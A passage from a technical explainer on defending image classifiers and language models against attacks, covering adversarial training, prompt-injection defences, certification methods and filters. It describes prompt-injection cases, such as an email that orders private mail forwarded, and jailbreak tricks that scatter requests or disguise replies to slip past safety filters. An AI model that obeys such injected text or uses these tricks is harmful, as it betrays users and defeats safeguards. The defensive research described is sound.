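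The figure for another CIFAR-10 network was also corrected, from 72.08% to 68.94%, below the original network's 71.07%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, RobustBench lists a correction from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the original's 42.66%. All three apparent gains disappeared under stronger attacks.

### How much more computing would help

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether larger networks and more images could solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results. For perfect synthetic images, two of these reduce to

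L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

where L is the loss on test pictures, N the number of parameters and D the number of images. The other letters are constants, and the β here is unrelated to the one in TRADES. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E remains however much computing the developer uses.

The fits showed that earlier developers had made their networks too large for the amount of training. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6% robust accuracy, about a point higher than the earlier 267-million-parameter network with the same training budget. The formulas predict that a network half the ideal size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss. A carmaker might accept the extra training because a smaller network runs faster in the car.

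The outlook for larger gains is poor. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 powerful graphics processors. These predictions extrapolate far beyond the experiments, which used a little over 10²² operations, so the time estimate in particular is very uncertain. They also assume that training methods do not improve.

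To find out why accuracy might stop at 90%, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their best network. On average, they classified about 64% of them correctly. If they had classified all the other pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.5%. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or made it look like something else. Without these pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

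These results suggest that 8/255 is too large a limit for some small pictures, because the original label no longer fits the altered picture. But three people from the research team are a small and possibly biased sample. The 90.5% also doesn't measure human robustness, since the attack targeted the network, not the people. Its close match with the predicted limit may be partly a coincidence.

### The cost in clean accuracy

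Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy but not what the same network would achieve after ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 models from RobustBench with ordinarily trained ones. The table gives averages, with losses in percentage points of clean accuracy.

| Pictures and limit | Models | Clean accuracy | Loss against matched architecture | Loss, exact matches only | Loss against best ordinary model |
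|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The matched comparison is the fairest measure of how much adversarial training reduces performance, because the best ordinary models often use better architectures. But Bunzel could find only a similar architecture for 94 of the 184 matched models. Using only the 90 exact matches changes the CIFAR-100 result most, though only ten CIFAR-100 models have an exact match.

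A loss of 7.6 points is large compared with an ordinary network's error rate. The typical matched CIFAR-10 network mislabels 4% of clean pictures, while the robust networks mislabel 12.5% on average, about three times as many. Newer models do better, but the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 are still 5.9 points behind the best ordinary model in clean accuracy. Across all four settings, only two robust models had a higher clean accuracy than their matches, each by about 0.4 points.

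The comparison has other weaknesses. The ordinary accuracies come from published sources with different training methods, and some robust models used extra images that their matches did not. Some figure captions also contradict the tables. One caption gives every CIFAR-10 model a clean accuracy of 64% or less, which is impossible if the average is 87.5%. *VanillaBench* also ranks MeanSparse first by its uncorrected AutoAttack score, though this does not affect the losses in clean accuracy.

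### Why robustness and accuracy may conflict

In 2018, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued that no training method can avoid some loss of accuracy on certain tasks. In their example, a classifier uses one strong signal and many weak ones to tell apart two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Suppose the strong signal is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time, and each of 10,000 weak signals equals 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

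Each weak signal is almost useless on its own, but their average has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of only 0.01. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so a classifier that uses the average is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every number by 0.06 can move the mean to −0.03, which makes this classifier wrong about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong signal is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

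Combining the signals more cleverly cannot solve the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the strong signal is right with probability p, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δ·p/(1 − p) under this attack. In the example, 99% clean accuracy limits robust accuracy to at most 19%. The weak signals correspond to the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs.

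The proof applies to an artificial task, and photographs may contain enough robust signals to classify nearly all of them. On this view, much of the measured loss in accuracy comes from having too little data. Wu and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained the same transformer for 1,000 passes with different proportions of synthetic images. With only the original photographs, it reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under PGD. With 90% synthetic images, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%. The gain may be unusually large because a transformer easily overfits a small collection and the researchers did not stop training early.

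Better data has clearly reduced, but not removed, the conflict between accuracy on unaltered pictures and accuracy on attacked ones in CIFAR-10, where both have risen since 2018. The attacks may make some pictures unrecognisable, which could explain errors on attacked pictures but not the remaining loss of accuracy on unaltered ones.

### What changes for language models

To train the email assistant in the same way, a developer needs an attack fast enough to run at every update, but a search for harmful prompts can take thousands of runs of the model. The developer also has to specify the desired behaviour, such as refusing a request or ignoring an instruction in an email, because there is no fixed label to preserve.

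**Training on known attacks.** The simplest method is to collect attack prompts that have worked, pair each with a safe reply and fine-tune the model to make that reply more probable. The developer also includes ordinary requests so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. R2D2, published in 2024 with the HarmBench test collection, is closer to adversarial training because it creates new attacks as the model learns. It keeps a pool of attack prompts and improves some of them at each update with a gradient-guided search, which takes less computation than starting afresh. Its developers reported that the trained model strongly resisted that kind of search, but was much less resistant to fluent attacks written by another language model.

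**Latent adversarial training**, described earlier as a way to remove backdoors, is also a min-max problem. The inner search finds a change to the activations, no larger than ε, that makes a harmful reply more probable. The outer step then changes the weights to make a safe reply more probable despite that change. Activations are continuous, so the search can use PGD and needs only a few steps. In 2024, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that a targeted version resisted jailbreaks better than R2D2 with far less computing. However, some of the changes may not correspond to any text a user could write, so training may partly go toward resisting impossible attacks.

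**Circuit breakers.** Zou and colleagues published this method in 2024. It tries to interrupt the internal activity that leads to harmful text, whatever prompt caused it. If h₀ is the original model's activations and h the trained model's, training lowers a weighted sum of two terms:

- max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful text, which pushes the new activations away from the direction of the old ones;
- ‖h − h₀‖ on ordinary text, which keeps the model's normal behaviour unchanged.

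The cosine is zero when the activations are at right angles. A model that starts a forbidden reply may then break off or produce nonsense. Training requires examples of harmful text but doesn't require searching for attacks. Zou and colleagues reported a large drop in harmful replies under many kinds of attack, with almost no decline in performance on ordinary tests.

**Ignoring instructions in data.** StruQ and SecAlign (Chen et al., 2024) address prompt injection. StruQ uses reserved markers to separate the user's request from the material the model reads, and a filter removes any copies of these markers from the material. The developers fine-tune the model on examples in which some of the material contains an instruction and the correct reply follows only the user's request. For example, if the user asks for a summary of an email that contains an order to forward private mail, the model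 learns to give the summary.

SecAlign also trains the model on the wrong reply. Let y⁺ be the reply that follows the user and y⁻ the one that obeys the email. Training minimises

−log σ( b · [ log( p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺) ) − log( p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻) ) ] )

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ the probability under the original model, and b a constant. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as y⁺ becomes more probable relative to y⁻, so the model learns to prefer one reply over the other. StruQ only makes the correct reply more probable.

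Chen and colleagues reported that StruQ stopped nearly all handwritten injections but that gradient-guided attacks still often worked. They reported that SecAlign also greatly reduced the success of gradient-guided attacks, with little effect on the model's usefulness. These are the developers' own results, and later attacks designed against several of these defences succeeded much more often.

### When the training is worth its cost

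Whether adversarial training is worthwhile for the road-sign classifier depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do. Suppose an ordinary classifier labels 96% of unaltered pictures correctly but fails on every attacked one. Suppose also that an adversarially trained classifier matches the best network from Bartoldson and colleagues, which labels 93.7% of unaltered pictures and 73.7% of attacked ones correctly. The trained classifier then gets 2.3 fewer right per 100 unaltered pictures and 73.7 more right per 100 attacked ones, so it makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than about 3% of all pictures. If an error under attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, training reduces total harm when attackers alter more than about 0.03% of pictures.

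The carmaker must also meet its specification of 98% clean accuracy and 90% robust accuracy. No CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench reaches either figure. Road signs have standard shapes and colours, so a sign classifier may do better, but the engineers would have to train one and measure its accuracy. If the only realistic attacker is a vandal with stickers, they should train on simulated stickers instead.

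Fine-tuning the email assistant to ignore instructions in emails is easier to justify, because StruQ and SecAlign don't require a search for attacks at every update and any incoming email could contain an attack. However, the company has to control the model's weights or choose a provider that has already done this training. It should also test requests such as "do what Anna asks in her last email", because a model that ignores every instruction in an email will fail at them.

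Training alone is unlikely to meet the assistant's specification, which requires that each malicious email succeed no more than about 1 time in 10,000. The company would also have to restrict what the assistant can do after an email fools it.

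## Prove that no attack within a limit can succeed

The robust accuracies in the previous section were all measured by running attacks, so a better attack could lower any of them. A certificate is a proof that no allowed change can alter the model's answer, so it covers every attack within the limit, including those not yet invented.

### What a certificate covers

Suppose an engineer certifies the road-sign classifier on one photograph of a stop sign, with a limit of 8/255. The classifier will then give the same answer for every picture in that photograph's perturbation set. The certificate holds only for that input, perturbation set and model, so another photograph requires its own certificate, a sticker falls outside the set, and retraining the classifier invalidates the proof.

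A certificate shows that the answer stays the same, but the answer may be wrong. A program that always answers "cat" would have a certificate for every input. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and for which they have a certificate. This figure is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

### Carrying an interval through a network

The simplest way to certify a network is to replace each input number with the range of values the attacker can give it, then work out the range of every later calculation. This is called interval bound propagation. Take a network with two inputs, two neurons and one output score:

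h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 0.1), s = h₁ − h₂ − 0.68

The network answers "stop" if s is above zero. For a picture with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, the neurons give 1.0 and 0.1, so s is 0.22. If the attacker may change each input by up to 0.1, the ranges are:

1. x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does h₁.
3. x₁ − x₂ − 0.1 lies between −0.1 and 0.3. The neuron replaces negative values with zero, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.3.
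4. s lies between 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.68 = −0.18 and 1.2 − 0 − 0.68 = 0.52.

The lower end is negative, so the engineer has no certificate. But the network is safe, because the lowest score the attacker can reach is 0.02. The interval calculation combined the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ to be 0.5, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ to be 0.7, even though no single picture can have both values of x₁.

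Errors of this kind build up with depth, because each layer treats the ranges from the previous layer as if they could vary independently. If the absolute values of the weights into each neuron add up to 2, each layer can double the width of the ranges, and ten layers can widen them about a thousandfold. For a deep network with ordinary training, the final ranges are usually too wide to prove anything. Developers can reduce the problem by adding the interval bounds to the training loss, so that the network learns weights that keep the bounds narrow.

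### Tighter bounds and splitting into cases

CROWN, published in 2018, keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. It encloses the bend in each neuron's response between straight lines. In the example, the input to the second neuron runs from −0.1 to 0.3, and over that range h₂ never rises above the line 0.75·(x₁ − x₂). Substituting the line for h₂ gives

s ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 0.75·(x₁ − x₂) − 0.68 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.68

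The right-hand side has a minimum of −0.03, at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3. This is much closer to the true minimum than −0.18, because x₁ now has the same value throughout, but it is still slightly too low for a proof.

Branch-and-bound closes the gap by splitting the problem into cases. If the second neuron is off, h₂ is zero and s is at least 0.8 − 0.68 = 0.12. If it is on, h₂ equals x₁ − x₂ − 0.1, so s simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.58, which is at least 0.02. The score is positive in both cases, so the picture is certified.

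A real network may have thousands of neurons that the attacker could switch on or off. Splitting on 30 of them could produce a billion cases, so a practical verifier uses good bounds to settle as many cases as it can without splitting them further. α-CROWN uses gradients to choose the lines that give the tightest bounds, and β-CROWN builds the on-or-off conditions into the bounds. The combined program, α,β-CROWN, runs many of these calculations in parallel on a graphics processor. With enough time, a complete verifier like this either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

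### What verifiers could handle in 2026

An annual competition tests these methods. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 16 main sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reported 13 tools and 24 main sets, with networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN won, settling 3,164 of 3,373 cases (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

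The table shows the winner's results on six of the sets. For VGG-16, the time limit is an average.

| Task | Parameters | Time limit per case | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
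| Road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The 94% depends heavily on the choice of problems. Almost a third of the cases came from the tiny sentence classifiers, and without them the figure is 91%. The CIFAR-100 and transformer sets also excluded pictures that a basic version of CROWN could certify, which made those sets harder. A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard a case is. Some of the VGG-16 cases let the attacker change only one pixel, while the transformer cases allowed changes of 1/255 to every value, even though the transformers have far fewer parameters.

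No tool proved robustness in any of the road-sign cases. A carmaker therefore can't assume that every classifier it downloads can be certified. Certifying road-sign classifiers may still be possible, since the networks in that set mostly used weights of +1 or −1 to save memory, and the cases came from only three photographs per network.

Verifiers are programs, so they can have bugs. In the transformer set, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, 77 more than the winner. A false proof there would be hard to catch because the set's designers had filtered out most pictures with known counterexamples. On other sets, ACT gave ten incorrect results. α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect result, on a set with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, settled 3,108 cases with no recorded errors. Proofs may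 also be wrong because many assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed a different approach in 2019 that doesn't require examining the network's internals. It turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. To classify a picture, g adds random noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common label. For each number in the picture, g draws the noise separately from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

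Let p be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label. If p is above one half, the theorem guarantees that g's answer stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If σ = 0.5 and p is at least 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is at least about 2.33 and the radius is at least 1.16.

The proof asks how badly an attacker could damage the vote knowing only p. Changing the picture by a length d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The two clouds overlap, so many copies that were likely before are still likely afterwards. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, explain the worst case as a packing problem. Imagine an opponent who designs f and must give the correct label to a share p of the original cloud. The opponent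 picks the points that become least likely after the move, relative to how likely they were before. These points fill one side of a flat boundary, and their share of the moved cloud is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ )

The correct label therefore keeps at least this share of the vote. With p = 0.99, σ = 0.5 and d = 1, it keeps at least 63%. The share falls to one half when d = σ·Φ⁻¹(p), which gives the formula for R. Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because the opponent's classifier would be a counterexample.

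An engineer can't know p exactly and has to estimate it:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify a large number of fresh copies, such as 100,000, and count how many get that label.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p from the count.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius. Otherwise, give no answer.

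Suppose 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get the label "stop". At 99.9% confidence, p is at least about 0.990, so the radius is again about 1.16. Even if all 100,000 copies get that label, the engineer can conclude only that p is at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. The radius then cannot exceed about 3.8σ, which is 1.9 for σ = 0.5. Ten times as many copies would raise this maximum only to about 4.3σ.

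These certificates can also be wrong by chance. At 99.9% confidence, an engineer who certifies 1,000 pictures should allow for about one invalid certificate.

More noise raises the largest radius that can be certified but makes the pictures harder to classify. With σ = 0.5, a typical colour value moves by about half its full range. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) shows both effects on handwritten digits. With σ = 0.25, one method that removes noise before classification had a certified accuracy of 85.4% at a radius of 0.75 but certified nothing at a radius of 1. With σ = 0.5, its certified accuracy was 80.0% at a radius of 1 and 53.0% at 1.5.

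### Certified accuracy on photographs

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, but they had to train the classifier on noisy pictures. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues instead cleaned each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, and passed the result to an ordinary classifier. The theorem applies to any f, so it also covers the two networks combined. Certified accuracy at the same radius rose to 71%. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) still pairs the same kind of diffusion model with a classifier that labels 88.6% of ordinary pictures correctly, and uses the 2023 method as a baseline.

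A radius of 0.5 is small for pictures of this size. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and changing each by 1/255 of its range produces a change of length 1.5. The change that made the model label the panda a gibbon had a length of about 2.7. But the certificate covers larger changes to a few values, such as moving one number by almost half its range.

The table below directly compares certified results on CIFAR-10 with results from attacks under the same norm and limit. The certified results come from Ladner and colleagues, who describe the networks as state of the art for certified robustness. α,β-CROWN could run for up to 1,000 seconds per picture. The last row shows the best RobustBench network from the previous section.

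| Network | ℓ∞ limit | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | – |
| Certified, wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | – |
| Certified, standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | – |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 93.7% | – | – | 73.7% |

At 8/255, the certified network labels fewer unaltered pictures correctly than the adversarially trained network does under attack. The method's main drawback is that training for narrow bounds restricts what a network can learn.

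In return, the engineer knows almost exactly how robust the certified network is. Its robust accuracy on these pictures is between 35.5% and 36.8%, and the only unresolved pictures are those on which verification timed out. For the adversarially trained network, AutoAttack gives only an upper limit of 73.7%. The true figure is probably not far below that, because years of stronger attacks have lowered results for such networks only slightly, but this has not been proved.

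The wide network at 2/255 may be more robust than the standard one, since its robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%. The verifier timed out on 1,433 pictures for this network, and those pictures alone took more than 16 days of computing. Faster verification could therefore raise certified accuracy without changing the network.

### Certificates for text

Text needs a different limit, usually the number of tokens the attacker may add or replace. Researchers mostly certify safety detectors, which are programs that flag harmful requests, because a detector has only two possible outputs.

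One approach is erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023. The defender removes the last token of a request, then the last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens, and runs the detector on every version. If the detector flags any version, the defender blocks the request. When an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end of a harmful request that the detector flags, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the defence must block it.

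This takes d + 1 runs when the attacker can write only at the end. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the defender has to try every combination, which takes 5,051 runs for two insertions in a 100-token request. Each extra run also adds a chance of a false alarm on a harmless request.

Randomising the input is closer to smoothing for images. Chen and colleagues studied detectors that hide each token with probability β, or replace it with a random one, and average the detector's verdicts over many such copies. Suppose the attacker replaces d tokens. With probability βᵈ, the random masking hides all of them, and the copy then contains nothing from the attacker. If the average verdict on the original request is p, the average on the altered one is therefore at least

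p − (1 − βᵈ)

The detector blocks the request if this average is at least a threshold τ. With β = 0.1 and p = 0.995, the average is guaranteed to be at least 0.005 after an attacker replaces two tokens. The guarantee does not extend to three replaced tokens, which would require p above 0.999.

The study's averages were about this small. With GPT-4o as the detector and random replacement, Chen and colleagues certified 50 harmful requests against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens. Three smaller models averaged between 1.02 and 1.86. The requests were short, and the researchers estimated that replacing about three well-chosen tokens would typically remove the harmful meaning, so a detector that follows the meaning could not have a much larger radius on them.

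Even these results needed a very low threshold. Chen and colleagues used a million random copies of each request and set τ at 0.000046, so a detector with yes-or-no verdicts would block any request that raised an alarm in 46 of them. Raising the threshold to 0.1 cut the average certified radius to zero in the configurations they checked. For masking, this follows from the formula, because with β = 0.1 replacing even one token leaves an average of at most 0.1. They chose the low threshold so that a set of harmless prompts would pass, but did not measure the false alarm rate on separate data.

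In a second test, the attacker could alter only the part of the input after the first ten tokens, including some padding. Llama-3-8B with random replacement then had an average radius of 6.41 tokens. The radius grew with more randomness and became infinite at β = 1. At that setting the detector used only the first ten tokens, which the attacker could not alter, so the infinite radius is less impressive than it sounds.

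None of these randomised certificates covers inserted or deleted tokens, and they apply to the detector, not to the language model behind it. They are still useful for checking attack results. When Chen and colleagues attacked randomised defences with 20 added tokens, the models still refused 62% to 88% of requests. The researchers doubt that the defences are that robust, because the randomness may have hindered the search for a successful attack. The certificates are far too small to establish whether it did.

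In the 2026 competition's sentence classifiers, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. The verifier checks a box drawn around the lists for a sentence and its known rewordings. A proof covers every list in the box, but the list for a new rewording may fall outside it, and a counterexample in the box may not correspond to any sentence.

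### When a certificate is worth having

Critics of certificates mainly object that the certified limits are small, that smoothing is slow, and that attackers can use changes the proof doesn't cover. The objection about speed is the easiest to assess. A classifier that processes 1,000 pictures a second would take 100 seconds to certify one photograph with 100,000 noisy copies, and a diffusion model would add to that time. The smoothed classifier needs far fewer copies when it doesn't have to report a radius, but a car would still have to run its network many times per frame. Bound propagation doesn't slow the network in use, because the engineer does the proof beforehand.

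The third objection is the most serious for road signs. A proof at 8/255 doesn't cover a vandal's sticker, and the carmaker would give up a lot of clean accuracy to get one. Certificates for stickers and rotations exist, but each needs its own proof. The objection no longer applies when the certified range is the real range of inputs. The aircraft collision networks in the competition have only five inputs, describing the aircraft's positions and movements, and engineers can check a property over whole regions of flight conditions. Three tools settled all 186 of those cases.

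A better attack cannot overturn a certificate if it stays within the certificate's limit. Robustness measured by running attacks, by contrast, has often fallen sharply under stronger ones, as it did for several of the networks that Croce and Hein tested. A proof at 2/255 will still hold in ten years if the verifier was correct and the network hasn't changed.

For the road-sign classifier, the engineers can sensibly use certificates as a second measurement. They can run the verifier on a few hundred test signs, perhaps at 1/255 or 2/255, and report the certified share next to the accuracy under attack. If the two figures are close, the engineers know the robust accuracy at that limit. If the figures are far apart, better attacks might still lower the accuracy under attack.

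The email assistant benefits much less. Its attacker can write an entire email of up to 5,000 words, so a guarantee against two replaced tokens leaves nearly every attack possible. A stronger guarantee would have to come from the design of the system. For example, the system could give the assistant no way to send mail to outsiders, whatever instructions an email contains.

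## Filter inputs and outputs, and limit what a fooled model can do

Image classifiers and email assistants remain vulnerable to some attacks even after training, so engineers add protection around the model. They can screen or clean its inputs, check its outputs, and restrict the actions those outputs can cause.

### Detecting attacked pictures

A detector classifies a picture as natural or attacked, so the system can reject attacked pictures instead of having to label them correctly. Some detectors are neural networks trained on both kinds of picture. Others apply statistical tests to the picture or to the classifier's internal activity.

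In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. They considered an attacker who does not know a detector exists, one who has its weights, and one who knows only how its developers trained it.

One of the detectors gives the classifier an extra label for attacked pictures. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks by the unaware attacker. The attacker who had the weights evaded it every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those that fooled an unprotected network. The attacker without the weights trained an imitation on separate data, and 98% of the pictures that fooled the imitation also fooled the real system. The detector's developers had not claimed it worked on photographs, and on the photographs in CIFAR-10 it had to flag 40% of natural pictures to catch 70% of attacks.

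To evade a separate detector, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier into a single network. Let M be the classifier's highest logit and d the detector's score, which is above zero when the detector flags an attack. They gave the merged network one extra label, "attacked", with the logit (d + 1)·M. If M is 5, a d of 0.2 makes this logit 6 and the network outputs "attacked", while a d of −0.2 makes it 4 and the network outputs the ordinary label. They then ran their usual search for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, which now had to fool both the classifier and the detector.

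Some detectors relied on quirks of a particular dataset. One measured how much a picture used rare patterns of variation, which were more pronounced in attacked digits than in natural ones. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border pixels, which are nearly always zero in the digit images but which attacks change slightly. An attacker could evade this detector by leaving the border unchanged, and the method found no difference on CIFAR-10. Another detector forced an attacker who knew about it to make changes nearly twice as large on digits, large enough for a person to start noticing, but on CIFAR-10 it rated the attacked picture as more natural than the original 80% of the time.

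### Cleaning the picture

Feature squeezing removes detail from a picture that an attacker could use. For example, the system might reduce each colour from 256 levels to 8, which turns both 202 and 210 into 219. It then compares the classifier's answers for the original and simplified pictures and raises an alarm if they differ too much. But rounding can also enlarge a change. A value of 200 becomes 182, but if an attacker raises it to 208, it becomes 219. Warren He and colleagues showed in 2017 that an attacker who knew the simplifying steps could find pictures that still fooled the system after simplification.

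Diffusion purification, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds random noise to the input, ideally enough to swamp the attacker's small changes but not enough to erase details the classifier needs. A diffusion model then removes the noise in many steps, and the classifier labels the result. The method resembles the smoothed classifiers described earlier, but it normally labels one cleaned copy instead of taking a vote over thousands, so it provides no certificate.

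Purification does not require retraining the classifier, and its first results were competitive with adversarial training. However, those results were hard to test properly, because an attacker has to calculate gradients through every cleaning step and the random noise changes the gradient on every run. In 2023, Lee and Kim repeated the tests with better gradients, averaged over many runs, and measured much lower robust accuracy. A carmaker that cleans its pictures should therefore measure robustness by attacking the cleaner and the classifier together.

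### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of which are attacks. Its filter detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. Each day it catches 95 attacks, misses five and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in eleven is a real attack. For half of the alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 10,500.

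The effect of a false alarm depends on what the service does with flagged requests. If it blocks them all, it turns away about 1,000 legitimate requests a day. If a person spends two minutes reviewing each one, the reviews take more than 36 hours of work a day. Sending flagged requests to a slower, more accurate filter is cheaper than having people review them all.

Test results can hide this problem. *Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection* (Shavit, 2026) describes a detector from the security company Silverfort that decodes disguised text, splits long inputs into overlapping pieces and has a language model check each piece. With GPT-5.2, it caught 98% of 400 attacks and flagged 2% of 200 harmless prompts. About 99% of its alarms were correct, partly because two-thirds of the test inputs were attacks. At the service above, where attacks are much rarer, only about one alarm in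 200 would be correct.

With another model, the detector caught 92.5% of the attacks and raised no false alarms. But a test of 200 prompts can't rule out a false alarm rate of 1.5%, and a language model wrote the harmless prompts. Shavit reports that the method took up to three times as long as the ordinary system. Shavit did not test it against attackers who optimise their prompts to evade it.

### Marking untrusted text and repeating the request

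The simplest way to protect a language model is to change its prompt. A developer can put markers around each email and tell the model to treat anything between them as data. Spotlighting makes the source of the text more obvious, for example by replacing every space in the email with an unusual character or by encoding the whole message. Sandwich prompting repeats the user's request after the email, so that the last instruction the model reads is the user's.

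These measures need few resources and no access to the weights. But Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that the measures generally rely on the model's learned behaviour and offer no hard guarantee. The model still reads the attacker's text and can follow instructions in it, and attacks tailored to these measures often succeed.

A separate input filter can search text for known attack phrases before the model reads it. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested his own open-source filter on 8,276 attacks from three outside collections. With only its fixed text patterns enabled, the filter caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler injections, which lacked the usual keywords.

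Adding more detectors has drawbacks. One that looks for rewordings of known attacks greatly improved detection on another test set, but it raised the false alarm rate from 0.9% to 3.8% on harmless prompts that used attack-related vocabulary. A second detector, which looks for sudden changes in writing style, scored perfectly on documents generated for the project but caught none of the 30 attacks in a fresh set. The combined filter caught 22 of them.

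### Training filters on written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe filters that Anthropic trained to stop jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It might permit explanations of school chemistry, for instance, but forbid advice on buying restricted chemicals. The developers built the filters as follows:

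1. A language model without safety training writes requests and replies for each category on the list.
2. Other programs translate and reword these examples and wrap them in known kinds of jailbreak. A language model also invents new attacks.
3. The developers fine-tune one language model to classify requests and another to classify replies, adding a large pool of harmless examples to limit false alarms.

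After each token the protected model writes, the output filter estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful, and it stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore see the reply as it appears instead of waiting for a check at the end.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would work on nearly all questions in the domain. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports showed answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave. Nine reports reached that level on more than six questions, often because the attackers had reworded the question into something more innocent or drawn out very long answers that scored well with the automated grader.

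The prototype was unusable in practice because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude website. Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller filters for chemical weapons alone. In automated tests using kinds of jailbreak left out of the training data, 86% of attempts succeeded without the filters and under 5% succeeded with them. These filters raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. But the thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype, not on these smaller filters.

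### Checking requests and replies together

The two filters shared a weakness because neither saw the whole conversation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that some attackers scattered a forbidden request across harmless-looking material for the model to reassemble. Others got the model to disguise its reply so that it made sense only alongside the request. Such tricks also make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, one trick cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%.

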